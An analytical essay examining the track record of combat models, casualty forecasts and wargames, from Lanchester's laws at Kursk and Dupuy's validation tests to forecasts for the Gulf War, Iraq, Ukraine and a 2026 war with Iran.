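With Bracken's weights, the linear law, the logarithmic law and the law with the best exponents differ in fit by no more than 0.06. Yet the extra Germans would have doubled Soviet losses under the linear law, left them unchanged under the logarithmic law and raised them by a third under the law with the best exponents. An AI that learned from these records would have very little basis for choosing between these predictions, however good it was at finding patterns.

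Commanders' decisions make the problem worse. On the days that Pincombe and colleagues studied, Soviet troop numbers in the fighting tended to be high when German numbers were high (a correlation of 0.6). L. R. Speight, who had written on Lanchester's equations, suggested that commanders send more troops where they expect a harder fight. An army's own size would then predict its losses, as in the logarithmic law, even if enemy fire caused all of them. The invented archive of 200 attacks was misleading for the same reason.

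Pincombe and colleagues don't accept this explanation. They compared the ratio of Soviet to German losses with the ratio of Soviet to German troops. Under the logarithmic law the two ratios should rise together, under the square law they should move in opposite directions, and under the linear law the loss ratio should stay constant. They found a correlation of 0.70 and concluded that the data "unequivocally" support the logarithmic law. That conclusion seems too strong. The Soviets had more soldiers in the fighting on 12 July than on any other day because they were counterattacking, and attacking may also have raised their losses. Using ratios doesn't remove the effect of this kind of common cause.

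They also multiplied the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day by the number of Soviet soldiers in the fighting. The product was strongly correlated with Soviet losses (0.89), as the linear law would predict if tonnage measures the amount of fire. But for most of the battle, the tonnage had no connection with the number of German soldiers. Lanchester's equations assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots, which apparently wasn't true at Kursk. The ammunition figures can't show what caused the losses, because heavy fighting both uses up ammunition and kills people, though they do suggest that the number of soldiers is a poor measure of what those soldiers are doing.

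Machine learning doesn't get around this. Coban (2001) applied it to battles in *Predicting battle outcomes with classification trees*. Das (2024), in *The Artificially Intelligent Deeply learned from Historical Battle data*, used neural networks to estimate Lanchester coefficients and exponents from the tank and artillery records of Kursk. Das's more complicated equations attribute tank losses to enemy artillery as well as enemy tanks, and he wants to use the results to train autonomous forces. A neural network may find the lowest point on an error surface more efficiently, but it doesn't make the surface less flat. Adding more causes usually makes the problem worse, because more combinations of them can then account for the same two weeks of fighting. Records of the war in Ukraine could cover years instead of days, which would help with chance variation, but they would still reflect commanders'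 choices about where to send their troops.

### The record of Dupuy's models

The published scores of Dupuy's models are much higher. Lawrence, who worked at The Dupuy Institute, reports in his history of these tests that the QJM got 93% of 81 Second World War engagements right. However, Dupuy's organisation had used 60 of the 81 to develop the model. The other 21 were a proper back-test (a test on past events whose outcomes the model had not been given), and the model scored 95% on them.

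Even the 95% is hard to interpret, because nobody published a formal report on the test. Lawrence suspects the percentages show how often the model picked the winner. He also thinks they describe the model after its developers had corrected it in response to the same tests. If so, the 21 engagements had become part of the development data too.

In 1979 Dupuy's organisation tested an improved QJM on 66 engagements. The model predicted the winner correctly in about 85% of them. Its error was 15% for rates of advance and up to 40% for casualties. The error for tank losses was about 80%, because the inputs included all armoured vehicles while the recorded losses included only tanks. Only five of the engagements were clearly new. Thirty-five came from the earlier 81, and 26 came from the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The developers had spent the previous six years checking the QJM's formulas against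 all the significant engagements of that war.

The Dupuy Institute ran a much better test in 1996 and 1997. It covered 76 engagements between forces of roughly battalion size, usually several hundred soldiers, in wars from 1918 to the 1980s. Other historians had collected the data for other purposes. One employee, Susan Rich, ran the TNDM, and Lawrence evaluated the results. Dupuy had died in 1995, so he couldn't influence the results, and the institute published the model's failures in detail. Lawrence acknowledges that the test was not truly independent, since the institute sold the model and employed both him and Rich.

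Lawrence (2019), in *Validating A Combat Model (Part V)*, reprints the results. With the CEV, the multiplier for the quality of the troops, set equal for both sides, the TNDM picked the right outcome in 68% of the engagements. The larger side won 67% of them, so a rule of always backing the larger side would have done almost as well. The Dupuy Institute's notes on the individual battles make it possible to work out the model's score for each period:

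| Period | Engagements | Larger side won | TNDM right, equal CEVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 23 | 17 (74%) | 13 (57%) |
| Second World War | 23 | 20 (87%) | 17 (74%) |
| After 1945 | 30 | 14 (47%) | 22 (73%) |
| All | 76 | 51 (67%) | 52 (68%) |

The TNDM was less accurate than the simple rule of counting soldiers in both World Wars, but much more accurate after 1945. The later result is evidence for the model, because it got nearly three-quarters of those battles right when troop numbers alone were useless for predicting them. But the model did worse than the simple rule on the Second World War, even though its developers had designed it mainly on that war.

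Casualties were harder to predict. Attackers lost 9.5% of their troops on average, while the model predicted 5.75%. Defenders lost 26.6%, while the model predicted 17.9%. The analyst preparing the runs had already included a multiplier of four in the predictions for every First World War battle, because he knew from experience that the model would need it. At Tu-Vu, a battle in the French war in Indochina, the Viet Minh attackers lost 1,200 soldiers, while the model predicted 208. The defenders lost 250 of their 420 soldiers, while the model predicted 140.

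Lawrence made two changes in response. He treated every battle shorter than four hours as four hours long, and he multiplied both sides' losses by 2.5 if either army put little value on limiting its casualties. *Validating A Combat Model (Part XIII)* (Lawrence, 2019) reports that, with these changes, the predicted losses for attackers are within five percentage points of the real losses in 60% to 75% of the battles, depending on the period. Lawrence worked out the corrections from battles in the same set, so these aren't back-test results. He does have one good piece of evidence for the 2.5 multiplier, which he calculated from seven battles against the Japanese. To his surprise, it also worked fairly well for the Viet Minh, the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese.

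Geldenhuys and Botha, critics from outside the institute, found discrepancies in the mathematics of one part of the QJM and suggested how to remove them in *A Note on Dupuy's QJM and New Square Law*. They also rejected Dupuy's modified version of Lanchester's square law as a valid model of attrition. Still, Lawrence said in 2010 that most of the combat models the Defense Department was using had never had any validation. The TNDM's weaknesses are unusually visible partly because its owners looked for them. Lawrence also reports that when the institute compared six methods of estimating casualties on 22 division-level battles, the TNDM did as well as or better than the other five.

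### Does an inferred CEV explain a victory?

In the second half of the 1996–97 test, the TNDM's score rose from 68% to 84%. For each battle, the analysts calculated the CEV that would have corrected the errors in the first run, then ran the battle again with it. The second run used information about the battle's result, so the 84% isn't a prediction. In the Dupuy Institute's account, Lawrence admits that the analysts had "juggled" the numbers. He argues that the exercise is still meaningful if one army's CEV against another is fairly consistent from battle to battle.

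In four battles of the 1982 Falklands War, the British had CEVs of 1.7, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.4 against the Argentines. British troops were professionals fighting mostly conscripts, so an advantage of about two is believable. But the British won all four battles and the first run had failed to predict those wins, so the calculation was bound to favour them. A more convincing test would have been to calculate the British CEV from three of the battles and use it to predict the fourth.

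In other battles the CEV was clearly compensating for errors. At Medeah Farm in 1918, the model's calculations gave the Americans a CEV of 8.065. One way of averaging would have reduced this to 4.13, but the institute's usual procedure reduced it to 1.58, which Lawrence considered more reasonable. The model still picked the wrong winner. At Mayache Ravine and La Neuville, also in 1918, the first run picked the right winner but predicted too many German casualties. The calculation then raised the Germans' CEV to lower their predicted casualties, and the second run predicted the wrong outcome.

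Lawrence rejects the charge that the CEV is a fudge factor, arguing that adding it barely changed the casualty predictions, so if it was one, it was "a damned lousy" one. This is a fair reply about casualties but not about winners, because adding the CEV alone raised the share of winners predicted correctly from 68% to 84%.

The difference matters most when somebody wants to change the outcome of a battle. In one engagement of Operation Veritable, a British and Canadian offensive in Germany in 1945, the model calculated a CEV of 1.3 for the British attackers. Lawrence could not entirely explain it, but he noted that the British had fired a massive bombardment to suppress the defenders. If the model underestimated the bombardment's effect, the CEV would have overstated the soldiers' own effectiveness. An AI trained on that result would learn that British infantry could attack successfully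 with fewer guns than it needed.

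## How accurate were calculated forecasts made before a war?

Forecasts published before the fighting starts are a much harder test of a combat model, because nobody can yet calculate a CEV from the result. The most complete set comes from the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

### The Gulf War forecasts

The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* collects estimates of how many Americans the war would kill or wound. In December 1990 medical planners at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly told the defense secretary to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. Barry Posen, a political scientist, based his estimate on casualty rates in Normandy in 1944 and in Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, used a combat model called the Adaptive Dynamic Model, and Dupuy used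 the TNDM. The political scientist John Mearsheimer (1991), in *Liberation in Less Than a Week*, compared the two armies' training and weapons without using a model and concluded that the ground war would be short, with few American casualties.

| Forecast | Expected ground attack | Killed | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical planners | – | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Posen | Frontal, about 20 days | 1,000 or more | 4,000–10,000 |
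| Epstein | 15–21 days | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 |
| Dupuy, preferred plan | Wide envelopment, 10–14 days | 1,154 | 5,759 |
| Mearsheimer | Breakthrough into Kuwait, under a week | Fewer than 1,000 | – |
| What happened | Wide envelopment, just over 4 days | 148 | 615 |

The last row gives the official count of Americans killed and wounded in action, from The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). Another 235 Americans died in accidents and other non-hostile circumstances. The medical planners' figure for deaths in action was 47 times too high. Posen's best case, Epstein's lowest figure and Dupuy's figure for his preferred plan were about seven or eight times too high. Only Mearsheimer's forecast was correct, but it gave only an upper limit and would also have been correct if 900 Americans had died.

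Dupuy's casualty forecast is hard to score because he made so many estimates. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) reproduces his estimates for five plans, from 380 casualties for an air campaign alone to 16,645 at the upper margin for a frontal assault. The 5,759 in the table comes from his own postwar review, *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts* (Dupuy 1991), but *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson 2020) gives his prediction as 3,337. Mearsheimer's estimate was lower than Dupuy's, as were the bottom ends of Posen's and Epstein's ranges, although Lawrence calls Dupuy's the lowest and most accurate public estimate. Dupuy did much better on the length of the war, predicting 30 to 42 days against an actual 43. Two errors cancelled out in that forecast, since the air campaign was much longer than he expected and the ground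 campaign much shorter.

The official numbers came partly from printed tables. Third Army, the headquarters for US Army forces in the region, was still forecasting 20,000 casualties in the first five days of ground combat. Anderson, a US Army major, describes a manual that gave planners daily loss rates for each type of operation and unit. A division attacking a fortified zone would lose 6.3% of its strength in battle on the first day and 3.2% on each later day. At those rates, a division of 15,000 loses about 2,900 people in five days, and seven such divisions lose about 20,000. (This illustrates the method and doesn't reconstruct the planners' calculation.) The manual's writers had taken the rates mainly from the First World War and the Korean War, and the table made no adjustment for how well the enemy fought.

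### Wrong plan or wrong model?

A forecast can fail because the war isn't fought the way the forecaster expected. The Dupuy Institute thinks the earliest official estimates assumed a frontal attack on Kuwait by one US Army corps and a force of Marines. The actual plan used two Army corps, which swung through the desert to the west. If so, comparing those estimates with the actual losses isn't a fair test of a model.

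Assuming the wrong plan explains only a small part of the error, however. Dupuy predicted 10,190 to 11,290 casualties for a frontal assault, and 6,853 to 8,053 for an elaborate envelopment that was much closer to what the coalition did. The second forecast was about 30% lower but still more than eleven times the actual number. Mearsheimer also got the plan wrong, expecting the main attack to break through a 20-mile stretch of the Saudi-Kuwaiti border. His forecast was still closer than Dupuy's, apparently because he better anticipated how badly the Iraqis would do in a mobile tank battle.

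Some of Dupuy's inputs were wrong too. He assumed 480,000 Iraqi soldiers against 435,000 from the coalition. A later US Air Force survey put the Iraqis at 336,000 in January 1991, and at 200,000 to 220,000 when the ground attack began, after desertions and bombing. The coalition had about 540,000 ground troops. Dupuy's model therefore calculated a fight between roughly equal armies, when the coalition outnumbered the Iraqis by more than two to one.

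After the war Dupuy reran the calculation, this time allowing for surprise and the effects of the bombing, and raising his estimate of how much better the coalition fought. The new result was 79 killed and 417 wounded in the ground war, close to the real losses. This might mean that the model works when its inputs are right, or that an analyst who already knows the total can match it by adjusting three numbers. The Dupuy Institute says his report left out the details of the calculation, so nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

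According to Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001), other modellers also had mixed results, predicting the course of the air campaign accurately but mostly overestimating US losses on the ground. Computers could calculate whether Iraqi radar would detect a stealth aircraft, but not whether Iraqi soldiers would fight or surrender. Some US units advanced too cautiously because they had trained against simulated enemies who always fought to the death. Davis and Blumenthal had already drafted their criticism of the Pentagon's models in March 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

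### Fighting 73 Easting again

The usual explanations for the coalition's low losses were that it had far better technology or that the Iraqis hardly fought. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, argued for the second. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, thought that neither was enough. US Marines in 1960s tanks, most without thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army did in its modern ones. Many Iraqi conscripts surrendered, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, fought back and counterattacked. Good armies had also fought bad ones in earlier wars, yet the coalition's death rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967. Biddle argued that modern weapons had made mistakes far more dangerous, so skilled attackers could destroy a clumsy defender with almost no losses.

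He tested this on the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three US cavalry troops with fewer than 70 armoured vehicles ran into a Republican Guard brigade. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire and another to friendly fire. Researchers then surveyed the battlefield and interviewed the participants. Orlansky and Thorpe say in *73 Easting* that no earlier battle had been recorded in greater detail.

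Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, entered these records into Janus, an Army simulator that represents individual vehicles and weapons. Biddle started from their work and ran a series of experiments in which he changed the technology and the Iraqis' mistakes. In particular, the Iraqis had parked their tanks behind mounds of loose sand, which were easy to see and didn't stop a shell, and their outposts had failed to warn the main force. The Americans had thermal sights that worked through the sandstorm. They also controlled the air, and weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to shelter outside their vehicles.

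| US advantages | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air control (as in the real battle) | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air control | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air control | Poor positions | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and air control | Neither | almost 50 |
| Air control | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Air control | Poor positions | 39 |
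| None | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Thermal sights and air control, but a straggling attack | Poor positions and no warning | more than 25 |

Correcting the Iraqi positions alone raised US losses from 2 to 5, and correcting the lack of warning alone left them at about 2. Correcting both raised losses to almost 50, whereas adding the separate effects would give about 5. Either mistake was enough to give the Americans an easy victory because of the simulator's rules for seeing and shooting. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its commander sees a target, so thermal sights can't detect it and the fight starts at short range. But a crew that hasn't been warned may not be in the tank.

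The value of technology also depended on the Iraqis' mistakes. Without thermal sights, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes and 37 more when they made only one. A study therefore can't give a single figure for the lives thermal sights save without accounting for how well the enemy fights.

### What can a simulated counterfactual prove?

Biddle's experiments avoid the problem of commanders sending more troops to harder fights, but they measure effects in Janus and not in the war.

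Christenson and Zirkle expected to have to adjust the simulation and were surprised that vehicle losses, averaged over three runs, were about right without adjustment. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the simulation differed from the real battle in other ways. The simulated American tanks fired 477 rounds, while the real ones fired 125. The simulated rounds were probably less likely to hit and kill than the real ones, and some were fired into empty sand mounds. Christenson and Zirkle also put a crew in every simulated Iraqi vehicle, although some of the real ones were probably empty.

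In Biddle's table, the Americans with thermal sights lost about two vehicles whether or not the Iraqis had warning, so the result of the real battle can't show whether surprise mattered. Without thermal sights, the same two versions of the Iraqi army inflicted 16 and 39 losses. Two simulations can therefore match the real battle and still differ by more than a factor of two in the losses they predict for a battle that was never fought.

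The size of the effects also depends on how the simulated soldiers behave. In nearly all of Biddle's runs, the American vehicles followed their historical paths no matter how many the Iraqis destroyed. Biddle reports that H. R. McMaster, one of the US commanders, said he would have used the same plan without these advantages. But commanders change their plans when they start losing. In one of Christenson and Zirkle's experiments, where both sides had thermal sights and the Iraqi tanks faced the attack, the Americans lost about 65 of their 67 vehicles. No real unit would have kept advancing until it had two vehicles left. Christenson and Zirkle similarly warn that in clear weather, which they simulated in one run, the Americans would really have had air support and probably used different tactics.

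Small choices in the setup also mattered. When the US Army simulated better Iraqi positions, its results were much closer to those Biddle got after correcting only one mistake. Biddle attributes this to the Army leaving the tanks' turrets exposed, while his tanks hid completely until they saw a target. His "mistake-free" Iraqis were also much better than an Iraqi army with two problems fixed would have been, because Janus gives every crew American-level skill by default.

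Other analysts rejected Biddle's explanation itself. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replies to several of them, including Daryl Press, who argued that skill and technology would each have been enough alone. Press pointed to the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle answered that defending is easier than attacking prepared positions, and that his Janus simulations had tested the harder case. The first point is strong, but the second assumes that Janus is right about whether either advantage alone would have been enough, which is the question in dispute.

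Biddle's runs show that his explanation is coherent and that, under plausible rules, the interaction between skill and technology can be very large. The Marines' low losses in old tanks are independent evidence that technology on the ground wasn't the only thing that mattered. But it would be unwise to rely on the figure of almost 50, or to assume that the interaction is the same size outside this one desert tank battle.

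### Iraq in 2004

The Dupuy Institute's next well-known forecast was about the insurgency that followed the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, and it didn't simulate any fighting. The institute's *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2016) explains that researchers compared Iraq with 28 earlier conflicts in which a developed country had intervened in a developing one. They looked at ten factors, such as population, border length and outside support, and put Iraq in the worst category on nine. In December 2004 they predicted that the insurgency would last about ten years and might kill 5,000 to 10,000 Americans, or more.

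US forces left in December 2011, after 8.7 years and 4,485 American deaths. The forecast was good, especially on the war's length, but it was made 21 months into the war, when 1,335 Americans had already died. Extending the same monthly death rate over ten years would have given about 7,600 deaths, near the middle of the institute's range. Counting only deaths still to come, the institute predicted 3,665 to 8,665, and the actual number was 3,150, below that range. Also, the 8.7 years is how long US troops stayed, which was a political decision, and the insurgency continued after they left.

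### Ukraine in 2022

In early February 2022, according to press reports, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues report in a 2022 study for RUSI that the Russian government planned to complete the invasion in ten days. Russia had far more tanks, aircraft and missiles than Ukraine and had spent over a decade modernising its forces. Zabrodskyi and colleagues estimate that Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1, four times the ratio in the three-to-one rule. The Russian troops failed to take the city and withdrew within six weeks.

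As in 1991, part of the error was about the plan of attack. Many analysts expected Russia to begin with a long bombardment and then attack with tanks, infantry and artillery working together, as its doctrine prescribed. Instead it sent columns down the roads towards Kyiv, expecting little resistance, and many soldiers learned only hours beforehand that they were going to war. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024), put more of the blame on the analysts. They describe a small group of experts with similar views who studied Russian equipment and doctrine closely but paid too little attention to whether the army could use them, and who largely neglected Ukraine's army. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency also admitted he had been wrong to doubt Ukraine's will to fight.

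These forecasts were mostly expert judgements rather than outputs of a published model, but a model that scored each side's weapons and assumed equal skill would have produced the same error.

### Which forecasts people remember

Before both the Gulf War in 1991 and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, forecasters could count weapons much better than they could judge how well an army would use them, and they overrated the less skilled army. That was the defender in the Gulf War, so the attack went much better than expected, but in Ukraine it was the attacker. An AI that learned from the Gulf War to lower its estimates of the attacker's losses would have done worse on Ukraine.

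Four or five cases can't establish how often such forecasts succeed, especially since people remember the forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. The press celebrated Mearsheimer's accuracy after the Gulf War, but when enough experts publish numbers, one of them will probably be close. The Dupuy Institute claims to be "three for three", counting the Gulf War, the 1995 intervention in Bosnia and the Iraqi insurgency. The Gulf War hardly belongs on that list, since actual casualties were less than half of 1,451, the lowest figure in Dupuy's range for any plan with a ground attack. Even three genuine successes would be weak evidence, since a coin has a one in eight chance of landing heads three times in a row.

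Failed forecasts also change what forecasters are willing to publish. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that analysts were warier of giving casualty estimates before the 2003 invasion than they had been before 1991. One analyst who did give an estimate, in Brookings' *Counting Casualties*, predicted about 100 to 5,000 American deaths. The range honestly reflected the uncertainty, but it was so wide that it would have been correct for either a quick victory or nearly nine years of war.

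Some forecasts can't be tested because people act on them. Fear of heavy casualties was one reason the US government dropped its plan for a frontal attack on Kuwait. The early estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded was far higher than the actual toll of the war that followed, but nobody can know how accurate it would have been for a frontal attack.

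## How often have wargames played by people anticipated real wars?

The casualty calculations made before the Gulf War failed partly because they misjudged how well each army would fight. Wargames might do better, since people play both sides. Nobody knows how often they have anticipated real wars, because armed forces keep many games secret and writers mostly remember the striking successes and failures. The evidence consists of some famous cases, several of which look different on closer inspection, and a small set of experiments on predicting decisions.

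### The US Navy and the war with Japan

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the real war, told students there in 1960 that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". According to Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, his one exception was the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships.

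The games did correct a serious mistake. Players first assumed that the fleet would cross the Pacific quickly, win one great battle and relieve the Philippines. As the college modelled supplies better, players realised that the fleet would need bases along the way, and their estimates of how long the advance would take grew from days to months to years. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) argues that the games contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the Navy's transformation. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he adds that comments on a 1933 game led the head of the Navy to revise the plan for a Pacific war into the one the fleet carried out in 1943–45.

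This is good evidence that the games were useful but weaker evidence that they were accurate. If a navy adopts a plan because of a game and then follows it, the war will resemble the game partly because the game shaped the plan. Another essay for the Hoover Institution treats Nimitz's remark as part of a myth. It argues that the Navy's leaders often dismissed the games, and that the games mattered mainly because they shaped the officers who played them.

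Despite the games, the war brought many surprises. Hot Air's *The games the Marine Corps plays* (2023), a column by a teacher of wargaming, points out that American torpedoes didn't work properly and that Japan had better pilots and planes. The Marines had used games to develop their methods for landing on defended islands, but early landings such as Tarawa did not go as the games had indicated. Japan's carriers took Pearl Harbor by surprise in 1941 even though, according to a history by the U.S. Navy, American carriers had made surprise "attacks" on the base in at least four major exercises in the 1920s and 1930s.

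Nimitz didn't know at first which games to believe. American intelligence about Japanese weapons was so poor that the college's teachers gave Japan different strengths and weaknesses in each game. One year its torpedoes were deadly and its ships fragile, and another year the reverse. This was excellent training, because students had to discover what they were facing before they risked a decisive battle. A few months into the war, Nimitz sent two officers to Newport to find out whether the college had ever got the Japanese right. They found two games with assumptions close to the latest intelligence and brought back the plans from those years.

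Some students had therefore played games close to the real war, but nobody could have known in advance which games those would be. With so many versions, as with the many published forecasts of the Gulf War, one was likely to come close, so Nimitz's claim could be true even if the games had little power to forecast.

The Marines' later games came closer to real forecasts. After a few landings, they predicted casualties and the time needed to take an island so accurately that one Marine called the predictions "eerie". The prediction for the next landing was badly wrong on both counts, although the method had not changed. Japanese officers had lost their own wargame and concluded that Japan couldn't win the war. They decided to make each island as hard as possible to take, hoping the Americans would tire and offer better terms. The Marines playing the Japanese side still followed the old doctrine.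 Their earlier accurate forecasts had depended on the enemy continuing to fight the same way.

### Pearl Harbor, Midway and the invasion of the Soviet Union

Japan's navy used one wargame well and another badly within about a year. When it first played out the Pearl Harbor attack, the carriers sailed straight towards Hawaii, and the officers playing the Americans found them far out at sea. The Japanese side sank more ships than it lost, but its losses were too heavy for the start of a long war. The planners changed the plan, played it again with much better results, and achieved surprise in the real attack.

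In the Japanese navy's wargame before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American aircraft sank two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, overruled the umpires and put the carriers back in the game, and the Japanese side captured the island. Weeks later, in the real battle, the Americans sank the same two carriers and two more.

The Midway wargame, which writers on wargaming use as the standard example of a suppressed warning, was only partly right. Masatake Okumiya, who umpired the game's attack on the Japanese carriers, later recalled that land-based bombers made it. In the real battle, land-based bombers hit none of the carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers sank all four. Ugaki may have been right to doubt the umpire's result. His mistake was to treat the loss of two carriers as an error to correct instead of asking how it might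 happen and what Japan would do next.

The German army wargamed its planned invasion of the Soviet Union in three sessions, ending at a simulated date in early November 1941. By then the players had destroyed 240 Soviet divisions and 60 remained. By the same date in the real campaign, the Germans had advanced about as far and destroyed 248 divisions, but 220 remained. The players had underestimated the number destroyed by about 3%. They had underestimated the number remaining by nearly a factor of four, because the Soviets raised new divisions after the invasion began. The game also ended before winter, for which the army was unprepared.

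Germany's games before the First World War had a similar political gap. One game showed that two armies would run out of ammunition two days before the campaign ended, so the German army created motorised supply units. But the games did not cover the diplomatic consequences of invading Belgium, which brought Britain into the war. Caffrey considers this omission more damaging than any error in what the games did cover.

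### Vietnam, Iraq and Ukraine

In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two games, Sigma I and Sigma II, about American options in Vietnam. Thomas Allen's book *War Games* implies that they predicted an American defeat, but Caffrey read the declassified reports and found that they don't support this. In Sigma II, the American side immediately bombed an expanded version of the Joint Chiefs' list of 94 targets and mined North Vietnam's ports, which the real government did not do in 1964 or 1965. Each game also covered only the first few months of American involvement, too little time for casualties to turn the public against the war. The journalist David Halberstam believed the games gave a fair warning that bombing would not work, and they may have, but they didn't simulate the war that the United States lost.

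The games before the 2003 invasion of Iraq had a clearer effect on the plan. Caffrey (2004), in *Red Flag For Joint Campaigns*, says they helped planners understand that Iraq would try to slow the invasion with irregular fighters in towns at important crossroads. The US Army therefore decided to swing west and bypass the cities. It did not expect the Iraqis to respond by coming out of the cities to attack. William Scott Wallace, the general commanding the Army's main force, remarked that this was "not exactly" the enemy they had wargamed against. (Early reports left out "exactly", which made the games sound worse than he meant.)

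The players correctly predicted what the Iraqis would do against one American plan, but the Army then changed its plan, and the Iraqis changed theirs. The games also had Iraqi forces fighting on after the fall of Baghdad, so the units on their way to Iraq when major combat ended were heavy combat units rather than ones suited to an occupation. More fighting did follow, but it was an insurgency rather than the kind of fighting in the games.

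Ukrainian, American and British officers held eight major tabletop exercises before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, according to a Washington Post investigation published that December. They concluded that, in the best case, Ukrainian forces could reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days and cut off the Russian troops in the south. The attack began in June, and after months of fighting the Ukrainians had advanced only about 12 miles.

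This was a serious failure, but it is hard to say how much the exercises were to blame. The Americans wanted a concentrated attack in the south, starting in April. Ukraine attacked in three places and started later, which gave Russia more time to lay mines and dig trenches. A best case is also not a forecast of the most likely result. But the Post reported that the United States had overestimated how quickly Ukraine's troops could learn to fight in a Western style, especially without Western air power. If the exercises shared that assumption, following the plan more closely would not have been enough.

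### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise, pitted a US fleet against a weaker enemy in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general commanding the enemy, destroyed most of the fleet almost at once. The Old Salt Blog's *Trump's War on Iraq* recounts that the organisers then restored the fleet, restarted the simulation and restricted the enemy's choices until the outcome was "scripted". Restarting an exercise can be reasonable, because crews can't practise on sunk ships, but the American victory in the second run was no evidence of how a real war would go. The first result was more informative, though it also depended on the simulation's rules for missiles and ships.

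Commentators returned to this story in 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran. US officials had played more relevant games about such a war for years, some of them at the Pentagon with dozens of participants. Former officials told The New York Times that players repeatedly concluded that Iran would respond to a major American attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the article in June as *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026).

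The United States attacked at the end of February, killed Iran's supreme leader and called for the fall of its government. Within days, Iran had almost stopped shipping in the strait. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who has run or played in several games about such a war, said, "I have not been surprised by anything the Iranians did." Nimitz had said much the same about Japan.

Pentagon planners had expected Iran to close the strait with large numbers of mines, which would have stopped its own tankers too. Partly for this reason, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that closing it would be "economic suicide". Iran instead relied mainly on drones and missiles fired from the shore, so it could choose which ships to attack. Its own oil kept moving for weeks, until the United States began a blockade in April. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Pathways for the War with Iran* (2026)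 describes a "toll booth system", in which some foreign ships passed after a diplomatic agreement or a reported payment of two million dollars. Expecting the wrong weapons had led American officials to misjudge Iran's incentives. Iran may have used so few mines partly because American forces attacked its minelaying boats during the war.

The exact cause of the closure is also unclear. The United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran did not try to close the strait. Pollack thinks the difference in 2026 was the attempt to overthrow Iran's government. If so, a rule such as "Iran closes the strait if America attacks" would mislead a president considering a limited strike.

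Other games gave different results. The American Spectator's *The Most Dangerous War Game Finally Happened* describes 14 years of mostly academic games. During the Obama and Biden presidencies, the Iranian teams tended to be more restrained because they expected closing the strait to bring war with the United States. They usually acted against Israel through allies such as Hezbollah. These results are compatible with those of the Pentagon games if the academic players faced a smaller threat. But both accounts are recollections from after the war had started.

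An economic game described in the Washington Examiner's *He war gamed an Iranian blockade of the Strait of Hormuz* is even harder to score. Its analysts calculated that oil would rise to $150 a barrel if none passed through the strait, compared with $65 without a crisis. But *The Iran war could last ‘deep into 2027’* (Ma, 2026) reported in August that the strait was not completely closed and that more oil was getting out, so the 2026 price can't be used to check the calculation. Games about how the war might end can't be scored yet either, because there is no outcome to compare them with. *Iran Used Limpet Mine Placed On Ship's Hull* (Altman, 2026) reported that American forces were still gathering at the end of October for a possible new air campaign.

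### Wrong games and ignored games

A game that gave a good warning can look like a failure if the people in charge ignored the warning. The clearest example is a Russian game of April 1914, in which two Russian armies advanced into East Prussia, where lakes made it hard for them to help each other. The officers playing the Germans left a thin screen in front of the northern army, moved most of their troops south and destroyed the southern one. Four months later, in the real war, the two generals who had led the Russian armies in the game followed what appears to have been the same plan. The Germans responded as they had in the game and destroyed the southern army near Tannenberg.

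In this case, the commanders knew the result, kept the plan and suffered the predicted defeat. Other cases rarely meet all three conditions. In 1938 General Ludwig Beck, the chief of the German General Staff, ran a game in which Germany defeated Czechoslovakia but was critically weakened. Hitler ignored the result because he thought the Czechs wouldn't fight. They didn't, so the game's prediction was never tested, though it may have been right.

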